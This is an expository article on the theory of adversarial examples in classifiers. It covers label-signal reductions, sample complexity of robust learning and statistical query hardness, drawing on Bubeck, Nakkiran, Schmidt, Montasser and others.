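# Accurate but Fragile by Construction: Computational Limits and Model Complexity as Barriers to Robust Classification

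## Adversarial examples and the added label signal

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an object to a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Spammers were evading filters this way by the early 2000s. The subject grew quickly after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks with excellent accuracy on photographs mislabel altered copies that a person cannot tell from the originals. They also coined the term "adversarial example" (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*).

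Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One proposal is that some classifier can withstand small changes to the input, but no practical algorithm can find it or run it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) and *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) construct artificial classification tasks in which this is provably true, which shows that the explanation is at least possible. Both papers rely on encoding the correct label faintly in the input.

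The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007. A step of that size corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file, and the altered picture looks the same to a person. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture with both labels). To choose the direction for each pixel, Goodfellow and colleagues computed how the network's training cost J changes with that pixel and moved the pixel the way that raises the cost:

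x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and ε the size of the step. Computing the gradient ∇ₓJ requires one backward pass through the network, so the attack takes little compute.

Random changes of the same size do far less harm than adversarial ones. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its n inputs and compares it with a threshold. If the weights have average magnitude m, an adversary who changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only εm√n when all the weights have magnitude m. For a 28 × 28 picture of a digit, that is 28 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between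 0 and 1. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits perturbed by 0.25 per pixel, although people can still read digits with changes that large.

### Losses and perturbation budgets

Let D be the distribution that produces pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and let f be a classifier. Three error probabilities matter, and Nakkiran defines them side by side:

- Standard loss: the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a random pair from D.
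- Noise-robust loss: the probability that f(x + Δ) ≠ y when Δ is random noise, uniform over all changes of size at most ε.
- Adversarial loss: the probability that at least one Δ of size at most ε gives f(x + Δ) ≠ y.

The adversary may choose Δ = 0 or whatever the noise would have produced, so adversarial loss is at least as large as either of the other two losses. A classifier is robust if its adversarial loss is low at a stated budget ε. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if its adversarial loss is at most δ on each of the two classes.

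The gap between these losses can be very large. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Its standard loss was 4.75%. An attack with a budget of 0.25 (in the ℓ2 norm, defined below) raised the error to 95.51%, and a budget of 0.5 raised it to 100%. A second network, trained on perturbed pictures, had a standard loss of 9.17% and erred on 17.52% and 29.10% of pictures at the same two budgets. Error rates under attack are measured with particular attacks, so the true adversarial loss can be higher but not lower.

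An adversary's budget must specify how the size of a change is measured, and three measures recur in this literature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate; the panda example had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007. For inputs made of bits, the Hamming distance is the number of bits the adversary flips. The same numerical budget can allow very different changes under different norms. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 coordinates, so changing every coordinate by 0.007 stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 but gives an ℓ2 change of 0.007 × √150,528, or about 2.7.

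All three losses compare the classifier's output with the label of the original input. Under another convention, the output at the perturbed point must match the true label of that point. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer this second convention, with good reason for tasks on bits. Consider a parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1. Flipping any one of those bits changes the right answer, so under the original-label convention even the true function has an adversarial loss of 100% at a budget of one bit. However, measuring the loss under the second convention requires knowing the true label at points that never occur as data. For the tasks below, the choice hardly matters, because the two classes lie so far apart that a small perturbation does not change the right answer.

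### Five explanations for fragile classifiers

A network that classifies about 95% of ordinary pictures correctly can be wrong about nearly all slightly altered ones. In May 2018, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible explanations, which they described as mutually exclusive. That November, they and Yin Tat Lee pointed out a missing case in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018). A robust classifier might exist, and even be known, but take far too long to run. They offered this as a better wording of the possibility that no robust classifier exists, and numbered it 1′. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) treated it as a separate case and arranged the five cases as five "worlds". The conference version of the original work, *Adversarial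 Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019), includes an example of the missing case but still lists only the original four.

Nakkiran used a different scheme with three hypotheses, all of which assume that a robust classifier exists. Hypothesis A is that learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning a standard one, B that it takes more computation, and C that the robust classifier itself must be more complex. The table compares the two schemes. "Efficient" means running in time polynomial in the input dimension.

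| Explanation | Who added it to the list | Nakkiran's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | Rejected |
| Robust classifiers exist, but none is efficient to compute | Bubeck and colleagues, with Lee | C (which is broader) |
| Finding an efficient robust classifier takes too much data | Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | A |
| The data suffice, but finding the classifier takes too much computation | Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | B |
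| An efficient method exists and nobody has found it yet | Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | None; can overlap with B and C |

Hypothesis C does not match its row exactly, because it depends on which class of classifiers is being considered, and the difference matters later. Suppose that every linear classifier is fragile but some slightly more complex function, still very fast to compute, is robust. Then C is true for linear classifiers even though an efficient robust classifier exists. A researcher who searches only among linear classifiers has also, in a sense, just not found the right algorithm. Nakkiran accepts such overlaps and gives the example of a standard training method that fails both because it is too weak a search procedure and because the networks it produces are too simple.

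The most pessimistic explanation is that no robust classifier exists, and the argument for it is geometric. Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi supposed that nature makes each image by applying a function g to a random Gaussian vector r with d coordinates, whose length is therefore about √d. If Gaussian space is divided into two sizeable classes, most points lie within a constant distance of the boundary, one that does not grow with d. A change to r of constant size can therefore change the label, and if g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the image moves by at most a constant times L. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn reply that people recognise pictures robustly, with a low though nonzero error rate, so L may be too large for the argument to rule out robust classifiers for real images.

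Human vision is important evidence in this debate. Nakkiran uses it to dismiss the geometric explanation outright, and Degwekar and colleagues also suggest that people are evidence that *efficient* robust classifiers exist for natural tasks. This second inference is weaker than the first, because a brain may be efficient in the sense of running in polynomial time and still perform a much larger computation than the networks researchers train. In that case, hypothesis C could still be true. Degwekar and colleagues also warn that polynomial time is only a rough measure of what is practical.

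The remaining explanations concern the search for a classifier. Nakkiran credits the proposal about data to Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, and the one about the computation needed for learning to Bubeck and colleagues. On the complexity of the classifier, Nakkiran cites earlier experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in which larger networks were more robust, up to a point. Before 2018, nobody had presented a task in which one of the computational explanations was provably the reason for the fragility.

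### Writing the label into the input

Such a task must be easy on clean inputs, since real classifiers do well on those, but intractable under small perturbations. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn achieve both by starting from a task that is hard even without an adversary and adding the correct label to the input in a form that an adversary can remove.

Call the hard starting point the base task. It consists of two distributions over vectors with d coordinates, D₀ for class 0 and D₁ for class 1. The new task adds one coordinate at the front:

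- for class 0, draw y from D₀ and output x = (0, y₁, …, y_d);
- for class 1, draw y from D₁ and output x = (ρ, y₁, …, y_d).

The added coordinate is the label signal, and ρ can be any positive number, however small. A classifier that outputs 1 when the first coordinate exceeds ρ/2, and 0 otherwise, has zero standard loss. This classifier is linear, and textbook methods such as logistic regression or a linear support vector machine learn to separate the classes in polynomial time.

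An adversary with a budget of ρ can set the first coordinate of every input to 0, which makes it the same for both classes and leaves only the base task. This attack is simple and requires no knowledge of the classifier. Degwekar and colleagues describe the same attack for inputs that are bit strings starting with the label, where the adversary sets the first bit to 0.

A short reduction turns any robust learner for the new task into an ordinary learner for the base task, so the robust problem cannot be easier than the base problem. This holds even if the learner combines the damaged signal with the rest of the input.

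Suppose an algorithm robustly learns the new task at a budget ε of at least ρ/2, measured in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. We can use it to learn the base task as follows.

1. Collect labelled examples of the base task. Since the labels are known, put 0 in front of each class-0 vector and ρ in front of each class-1 vector. The result has exactly the distribution of examples from the new task.
2. Run the robust learner on these examples. It returns a classifier f with adversarial loss at most δ.
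3. For a fresh vector y with unknown label, output h(y) = f(ρ/2, y).

The third step is where the budget comes in. Nobody knows whether the first coordinate for the fresh y ought to be 0 or ρ, so the procedure puts in the value halfway between. If the true label is 0, the point (ρ/2, y) is a perturbation of (0, y) of size ρ/2. If the true label is 1, it is a perturbation of (ρ, y), again of size ρ/2. Both lie within the adversary's budget. So whenever h(y) is wrong, there is a permitted perturbation on which f is wrong, and that input counts towards the adversarial loss of f. It follows that

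standard loss of h on the base task ≤ adversarial loss of f on the new task ≤ δ.

The procedure uses no more examples than the robust learner, and its running time is the same apart from writing one extra number per example. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the base task, none can robustly learn the new one.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn state their result for budgets ε > ρ. With the halfway value, a budget of ρ/2 is enough. At any smaller budget, the adversary cannot push the first coordinate across the threshold, so the trivial linear classifier has an adversarial loss of zero. The new task therefore goes from trivial to at least as hard as the base task at ε = ρ/2.

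Their hardness proof concerns statistical query algorithms, which receive approximate averages of functions over the data rather than individual examples. The reduction also applies to these algorithms. A query is a function ψ of the input, and the answer is its approximate average over each class. A query ψ(x) about the new task can be answered with two queries about the base task, ψ(0, y) for the average over class 0 and ψ(ρ, y) for the average over class 1. A robust learner that makes T queries therefore yields a base-task learner that makes at most 2T queries.

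The argument also works when the classifier itself is hard to compute. Suppose that no fast algorithm, however it was found, predicts the base label noticeably better than random guessing. For any fast classifier f on the new task, h(y) = f(ρ/2, y) is equally fast, so it errs about half the time, and the adversarial loss of f is at least about one half. Nakkiran uses the device this way, with a base label that takes exponential time to compute.

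### A worked case

If base inputs have 900 coordinates, each of typical size 1, a whole input has length about √900 = 30. With ρ = 0.01, the label signal is at most 1/3000 of that length, and anyone who plotted the data without knowing where to look would be unlikely to notice it. The linear classifier with its threshold at 0.005 still classifies every input correctly.

With a budget of 0.004, the adversary can lower the first coordinate of a class-1 input from 0.01 only to 0.006, and the linear classifier is still always right. With a budget of 0.005, the adversary can move both classes to the same value. With a budget of 0.01, it can turn any class-1 input into (0, y), which the classifier labels 0, and make the opposite change to any class-0 input, which the classifier then labels 1. The classifier's adversarial loss is therefore 100%. If another learner produced a classifier with an adversarial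 loss of 3% at a budget of 0.005, the reduction would turn it into a classifier with at most 3% error on the base task. So if no efficient learner can get below 49.9% error on the base task, none can get below 49.9% adversarial loss on the new one.

Random noise again behaves differently from adversarial perturbations, and its effect depends on the norm. Noise spread evenly over an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.01 in 901 dimensions changes each coordinate by only about 0.0003, so it almost never pushes the signal across the threshold. Uniform ℓ∞ noise of size 0.01 changes every coordinate by up to 0.01, and the linear classifier then errs a quarter of the time. A single faint coordinate is therefore a poor model of image classifiers that withstand ℓ∞ noise. Nakkiran fixes this in the formal version of the construction by repeating the signal across many coordinates.

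### What the base task has to supply

The reduction gives a lower limit on the difficulty of the new task, and a robust classifier for the base task gives an upper limit. If g is such a classifier at budget ε, it can be applied to the last d coordinates of the new input, ignoring the first. A perturbation of the whole input within this budget changes those d coordinates by at most ε, so the combined classifier has the same adversarial loss as g. Robustly learning the new task is therefore at least as hard as learning the base task in the ordinary sense, and at most as hard as learning it robustly.

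The lower limit is slightly stronger than that. In the ℓ∞ norm, moving the first coordinate to ρ/2 does not reduce the adversary's budget for the other coordinates, so h is robust at the full budget ε. In the ℓ2 norm, the remaining budget is √(ε² − ρ²/4). With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, this is 0.0999, a negligible loss. When the budget is well above ρ, adding the signal makes the standard problem easy and barely changes the robust one.

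So adding the label signal is not enough. If the base task had no robust classifier, the new one would have none either, and computational limits would not explain its fragility. The base task must be intractable, yet keep its two classes far enough apart that a robust classifier exists at budgets much larger than ρ. Finding such a task is the difficult part. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn hide two separated distributions in an unknown subspace, while later papers use cryptography.

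Gourdeau and colleagues published a general reduction that produces the separation from any hard learning problem on bits, for an adversary with a Hamming budget. The reduction starts from a class of functions on n bits that no efficient algorithm can learn in the standard sense, that is, from polynomially many random examples, with a small error and high probability of success. It repeats each of the n bits 2k + 1 times in a row and then appends one bit that holds the label. With n = 100 and k = 3, each bit appears seven times and the input has 701 bits. An adversary who may flip k = 3 bits can flip the label bit but cannot change the majority in any block of seven copies. A classifier that takes the majority vote in each block and then applies the right function to the results is therefore perfectly robust.

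Learning a robust classifier for the encoded task is at least as hard as learning the original task. Given a robust learner, one could encode the training examples, run the learner on them, and classify a new input by repeating its bits and filling in the last one at random. A wrong guess is a single flip, which is within the attack budget, so a classifier that is robust on the encoded task is accurate on the original one. Robust learning is therefore hard as long as some function class is hard to learn. The obstacle is purely computational, since a learner with unlimited time needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. The example's weakness is that the attack is small. Three flips in 701 bits is 0.4% of the input, and the share shrinks roughly as 1/(2n) for longer inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues note that error-correcting codes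 allow a larger share because they protect the bits using fewer extra bits than repetition.

### In what sense a classifier must use the signal

An accurate classifier has to depend on the fragile signal only when computing time or model complexity is limited, a condition that summaries of these results often omit. The robust classifier of the previous paragraphs ignores the signal and loses no accuracy. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn note that a learner with unlimited computing time can ignore the first coordinate and find a robust classifier from a number of examples proportional to d.

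We can bound how heavily an efficient classifier must rely on the added label. Suppose the two classes are equally common and every efficient algorithm errs on the base task with probability at least 1/2 − η, for some small η. Let f be an efficient classifier for the new task with standard loss δ. If the first coordinate of every input is set to 0, class-0 inputs don't change, so they contribute at most δ to the error. But f(0, y) is an efficient classifier for the base task, so its total error is at least 1/2 − η, and class-1 inputs must contribute at least 1/2 − η − δ. Since they make up half of all inputs, f misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − 2η − 2δ of them. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, an efficient classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data gets at least 97.8% of class-1 inputs wrong when their first coordinate is set to 0.

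The scope of this conclusion depends on the base task. If the base task is hard to compute, the conclusion holds for every efficient classifier. If it is only hard to learn, the conclusion holds for classifiers that an efficient algorithm produces from data, but someone who knows the hidden structure can write down an efficient classifier that ignores the signal.

The argument also works when classifiers are limited in form rather than in running time. The proof only requires that an allowed classifier remain allowed when one of its inputs is held fixed, which is true of linear classifiers with an adjustable threshold. For example, suppose the base input is two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 when their signs differ. No straight line gets more than three of the four cases right. With an added label signal of size ρ, a linear classifier can be perfect on clean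 data, but every linear classifier has an adversarial loss of at least 25% at any budget of ρ/2 or more. The rule "output 1 if the product of the two numbers is negative" needs only one multiplication and is perfect at every budget below 1. Hypothesis C holds for linear classifiers in this example.

If the base task is easy for the classifiers and training methods in use, the proof does not show that an accurate classifier must depend on the added signal. A network might still come to depend on it, since ordinary training rewards any accurate cue, but that would be a result of training and would need to be established by experiment.

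Ilyas and colleagues discuss the paper by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn and the one by Nakkiran in an appendix on rival accounts of adversarial examples, under the heading of theoretical constructions that "incidentally exploit non-robust features". They write that both constructions "add a low-magnitude signal to each input that encodes the true label". They define a feature as any function from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels written as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average, and non-robust if the adversary can push that average below zero.

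The label signal fits this definition. The rescaled first coordinate, 2x₁/ρ − 1, equals the label, so its average product with the label is 1, the largest possible value. An adversary with budget ε can lower this average to 1 − 2ε/ρ, which is zero at ε = ρ/2 and −1 at ε = ρ, where the feature gives the wrong class every time.

The label signal's role in the proofs can fairly be called incidental. In both constructions, this fragile feature accounts only for the high accuracy on clean data, and a limited learner or classifier cannot do without it because the base task is hard. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers to useful but fragile features, and they support this view with experiments on real images.

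## How much training data robust classification needs

Limited computing power can explain fragile classifiers only if the training data contain enough information to find a robust one. Bubeck and colleagues therefore devote the first half of their 2018 paper to data alone, with no limit on the learner's computing time. They prove that if every task in a family has a robust classifier, a learner can find one from relatively few examples.

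### Minimising the robust loss on the sample

The learner knows the family of tasks but not which member it faces. Suppose that each task has a classifier whose adversarial loss at budget ε is at most δ on each class, and let F be a set containing one such classifier per task. The learner draws n examples from each class. For every f in F, it computes the share of each class's examples on which some permitted perturbation makes f err, and it returns the classifier whose larger share is smallest. This procedure is robust empirical risk minimisation, or robust ERM. The returned classifier has adversarial loss at most δ + δ′, with probability at least 2/3, once n is of order

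((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · log|F|

The proof starts with a single classifier of true adversarial loss p, which each random example fools with probability p. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far the average of many independent trials strays from its mean, shows that the loss on the sample is within a few multiples of √(p/n) of p with high probability. A union bound then adds up the failure probabilities of all the classifiers in F. Allowing deviations of order √(p · log|F|/n) keeps the total below 1/3, so all the estimates are accurate at once with probability above 2/3.

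With the stated n, the robust classifier for the actual task has a sample loss of at most δ + δ′/2. Any classifier whose true loss exceeds δ + δ′ has a sample loss above δ + δ′/2, so the learner never returns it.

The required sample stays small because it grows with the logarithm of the number of possible tasks. Suppose there are 2^d tasks, each with a perfectly robust classifier (δ = 0), and the goal is an adversarial loss of at most 5%. A classifier with a higher loss on one class has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of making no adversarial errors on n examples of that class. The chance that any of the 2^d candidates passes this test despite too high a loss is at most 2^d × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 1/3 at about 13.5 examples per dimension. For d = 900, that is roughly 12,200 examples of each class. Doubling d to 1,800 squares the number of tasks but only doubles the sample. The computation grows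 much faster than the sample because the learner checks every candidate, and 2^900 has 271 digits.

The factor in front grows with the best classifier's adversarial loss, δ. For δ′ = 0.01, it is 100 when δ = 0 and 1,100 when δ = 0.1.

### Infinite families

When tasks depend on a real-valued parameter, F is usually infinite, so the log|F| bound is useless. Instead, one can choose finitely many representative tasks so that every task in the family is close to one of them, and search only among the representatives' robust classifiers. The smallest possible number of representatives is the family's covering number, and its logarithm replaces log|F| in the bound.

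"Close" has to mean that a classifier robust for one task stays robust for the other. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, has this property. "Some permitted perturbation of the input fools f" is an event, so switching to a task within total variation distance δ′ raises the adversarial loss of f by at most δ′. The learner then ends with a loss of at most δ + 2δ′, where one δ′ accounts for the switch and the other for the finite sample.

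Total variation, however, can be large even when two distributions produce nearly identical pictures. If one distribution produces the same pictures as another but with every pixel 0.001 brighter, the two may have no picture in common, which puts them at the maximum distance of 1. The W∞ (infinity-Wasserstein) distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest r such that one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any probability farther than r. If two tasks are within W∞ distance ε′, every input of one has a partner in the other at most ε′ away, so a classifier robust at budget ε for the first is robust at budget ε − ε′ for the second, with no added errors.

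W∞ alone is too strict in the opposite way, because even a tiny amount of probability far from the rest makes the distance large. Bubeck and colleagues therefore combine the two distances. A representative counts as close to a task if we can turn it into that task by changing a small share δ′ of the probability arbitrarily and then moving everything by at most ε′. The learner then achieves adversarial loss at most δ + 2δ′ at budget ε − ε′.

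This combination suits generative models, neural networks that turn random Gaussian input into synthetic data. Suppose such a network, with m weights between −B and B, ℓ layers and at most d units per layer, approximates the distribution of each class. Rounding every weight to a fine grid then gives a cover. Rounding errors can grow by a factor of up to dB per layer, so the grid spacing must shrink exponentially with ℓ. Very large Gaussian inputs could still cause large output errors, but they are rare, and the total variation part of the distance accounts for them. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order mℓ · log(dB/δ), where δ is now the precision of the cover.

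The required sample thus grows only in proportion to the number of weights and the number of layers, up to a logarithm. It can still be large in practice. A generator with a million weights, ten layers, 1,000 units per layer, B = 1 and δ = 0.01 needs about 115 million examples, before multiplying by the factor for the target loss and an unspecified constant. By comparison, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be far lower, but the theorem rules out only an exponential need for data.

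### Two Gaussians that need more data for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), compared the amount of data needed for robustness with the amount needed for ordinary accuracy. In their main model, an unknown vector θ has d coordinates and length about √d. An example with label y = ±1 is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where σ is a small constant times d^(1/4).

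One example is enough for a standard loss below 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result, w, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, θ contributes about d to the score, and the noise contributes about σ²√d, a small fraction of d.

The largest shift an ℓ∞ adversary can cause is again ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. The weights are large here because w is mostly noise, so its coordinates are of size about σ, while those of θ are of size about 1. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n, and the classifier becomes robust once n is of order ε²σ², that is, ε²√d.

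For example, suppose d is a million, σ is 10, and each coordinate of θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. After one example, the score on clean inputs is about 1,000,000 with noise of about 100,000, so the classifier almost never errs. But an adversary with ε = 0.6, a small fraction of the noise in each coordinate, can shift that score by 4.8 million. After 40 examples, the adversary can shift the score by only about 900,000 and the noise is about 19,000, so the classifier withstands nearly every attack.

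In the numerical case above, any algorithm that learns from one example has an expected adversarial loss of at least 49.9%. The proof in the full version of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* is based on what the learner still does not know about θ. Given n examples, new inputs from class +1 follow a Gaussian distribution around some vector z, and those from class −1 follow the same distribution around −z. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in magnitude, the adversary can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier errs half the time. The loss stays close to one half while n is below order ε²√d/log d, and this lower bound nearly matches the number of examples that averaging needs.

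How much more data robustness needs than accuracy depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made of +1s and −1s, each agreeing with a class pattern slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer reduced the data that networks needed for robustness on MNIST, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

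Schmidt and colleagues also measured the effect of limited data on networks under adversarial training. This method fits a network to perturbed versions of its training pictures, which approximates robust ERM. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training set completely even under attack. On new pictures, it was 87% accurate without an attack and 47% accurate under one. This is evidence that limited data contribute to fragility on real images, but it comes from one training method and doesn't show that every method would need more pictures.

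### Why the two results are compatible

Schmidt and colleagues show that robustness can require more data than accuracy, but Bubeck and colleagues show that it does not require exponentially more. They point out that the Gaussian model is essentially a family of 2^d tasks, so their general method would find a robust classifier from order d examples. Averaging needs only order √d because it uses the Gaussian form.

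The Gaussian model therefore supports Nakkiran's hypothesis A, that robust learning takes more data, but does not show that the amount is prohibitive. Whether a factor of √d matters depends on how many examples accuracy alone requires. For a picture with 150,528 coordinates, √d is about 388. Collecting 388 examples instead of one is easy, but collecting 388 million pictures instead of a million would be a serious obstacle. The Gaussian model does not establish that the same factor applies to real images.

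### Guarantees for every distribution

Learning theorists usually look for a sample size that works for any data distribution. In the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner must, with high probability, output a classifier whose loss is within some α of the loss of the best classifier in a fixed class H.

The relevant measure of H is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. H shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in H produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, written v here, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points in a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Ordinary PAC learning needs on the order of v/α examples if some classifier in H is perfect (the "realizable" case), and on the order of v/α² otherwise.

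In robust learning, a perturbation map assigns each input x a perturbation set, which contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that robust ERM can fail in this setting however large the sample. Its example starts from points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at a few points inside some of these sets, and no two classifiers share any of these exceptions. The class has a VC dimension of at most 1, yet its classifiers can be fragile on any combination of the original points. The full construction keeps only classifiers that are fragile somewhere, so a learner that must choose one of them cannot determine from the sample whether its choice is fragile on unseen points. This is consistent with the theorem for finite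 families, because the number of classifiers grows exponentially with the number of points and its logarithm exceeds the sample size.

A learner can avoid this problem by returning a classifier outside the class, which is called improper learning. In this example, a majority vote of any three classifiers is +1 everywhere, since at most one of them outputs −1 at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. Their bound on the sample size was of order v·v*/α in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, obtained by exchanging the roles of points and classifiers, and it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10, v·v* could reach 20,470, while the corresponding factor for ordinary learning is 10.

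In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026), Hanneke and Shaeiri closed this gap by proving that, for every perturbation map, order v/α examples suffice in the realizable case and order v/α² in general. These rates match those of ordinary PAC learning up to constant factors. No better rate can hold for all maps, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can change nothing. Montasser (2026) obtained the realizable result independently and slightly earlier, by a different proof, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*.

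The 2026 theorems do not contradict the Gaussian example. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires on the order of d examples, with or without an adversary. The Gaussian data are much easier than the worst case, and on them learning an accurate classifier takes one example and learning a robust one takes about √d.

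### Binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner, binomial bagging, runs robust ERM on every subset of the m training examples and combines the resulting 2^m classifiers by vote. Equivalently, a fair coin flip determines whether each example is used to train a given classifier. The proof for the realizable case is based on how often the vote fails on an example left out of the training set.

1. Call an example bad if, after its removal, the vote errs on some permitted perturbation of it. Fix one such perturbation, the witness, for each of the q bad examples.
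2. At least half of the subsets that omit a bad example produce classifiers that err on its witness. That is at least a quarter of all subsets, so a classifier errs on q/4 witnesses or more on average. It follows that at least one sixteenth of the subsets err on q/5 witnesses or more.
3. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors on q witnesses when q is at least v. One pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/v)^v) subsets.
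4. Robust ERM is correct on every perturbation of every example it sees. All the subsets behind this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so.

Steps 3 and 4 together require 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v, which is false once q exceeds 60v. So at most 60v examples are bad, however large m is. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, the vote fails on at most 1% of left-out examples. Averaging over training sets of different sizes turns this into a guarantee that holds with high probability. When no classifier in H is perfectly robust, the learner also uses held-out data to choose the share of votes an answer needs.

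### The cost of each minimisation

These learners use robust ERM as a black box, and their analysis counts training examples but not the computation each call takes. Training on all 2^m subsets is infeasible, but a random selection suffices. Montasser's learner needs only order v* calls in the realizable case. Montasser also proves that for some classes, every learner that makes fewer than v* calls fails, even with unlimited data. With v = 10, that can mean 2,047 calls, whereas ordinary learning reaches an optimal rate with only three calls to an ordinary minimiser. In this model, robustness requires more computation but no more data.

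Each call to robust ERM may itself be intractable. It must find a classifier in H that withstands every permitted perturbation of every training example, or comes as close to this as possible, and even checking one candidate can require a difficult search over perturbations. Montasser notes that an efficient method for robust ERM would make robust learning efficient in the realizable case. This holds only if v* is moderate, as it is for linear classifiers. For such classes, if robust learning is intractable despite ample data, robust ERM must be intractable too. Bubeck and colleagues' hidden-subspace task is an example of robust learning that is intractable despite ample data, at least for statistical query algorithms.

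## The hidden-subspace task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn

Efficient learners must fail at the base task even though order d examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues build such a task from Gaussian noise in d dimensions. In a few hidden directions, they replace the noise with one of two patterns, which determines the label. The patterns are far enough apart to survive perturbations, but their averages are so close to those of plain Gaussian noise that they give very little help to a learner who does not know the directions.

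### Learning from averages

Nobody can yet prove that such a task is hard for every efficient algorithm, because a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Bubeck and colleagues instead prove hardness for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, a restricted class that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. An SQ learner submits queries instead of seeing examples. Each query is a function ψ from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner receives estimates of the average of ψ over class 0 and over class 1, each within τ of the true value. The errors can be anything within this precision τ, including whatever is least helpful to the learner. After T queries, the learner must output a classifier.

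A learner with real data can imitate this procedure by averaging ψ over a sample. The average of n examples is typically off by about 1/√n, so one query at precision τ takes about 1/τ² examples, and T queries take about T/τ². At a precision of 0.01, 1,000 queries take about 10 million examples.

Many common methods fit the model. Gradient descent needs only the average gradient over the data at each step, which amounts to one query per weight after rescaling. Bubeck and colleagues also list logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent. Spectral and moment-based methods fit too. Nearest-neighbour classification does not fit, because it compares a new input with individual stored examples. Bubeck and colleagues still expect it to fail on their task, because the distances from a new input to the stored examples have nearly the same distribution for each class.

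An SQ lower bound counts only the learner's queries. It holds however long the queried functions take to evaluate and however long the learner computes between queries. Unlike results based on cryptography, it needs no unproved assumption, but it does not cover algorithms that exploit individual examples.

### Two patterns with Gaussian moments

The moments of a distribution are the averages of t, t², t³ and so on. They are the most obvious averages for a learner to examine, so both patterns should have the same low moments as a standard Gaussian. The smallest pair that works is this:

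| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | −1, 1 | −√3, 0, √3 | all real numbers |
| Probabilities | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | bell curve |
| Average of t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of t² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of t³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of t⁴ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of t⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
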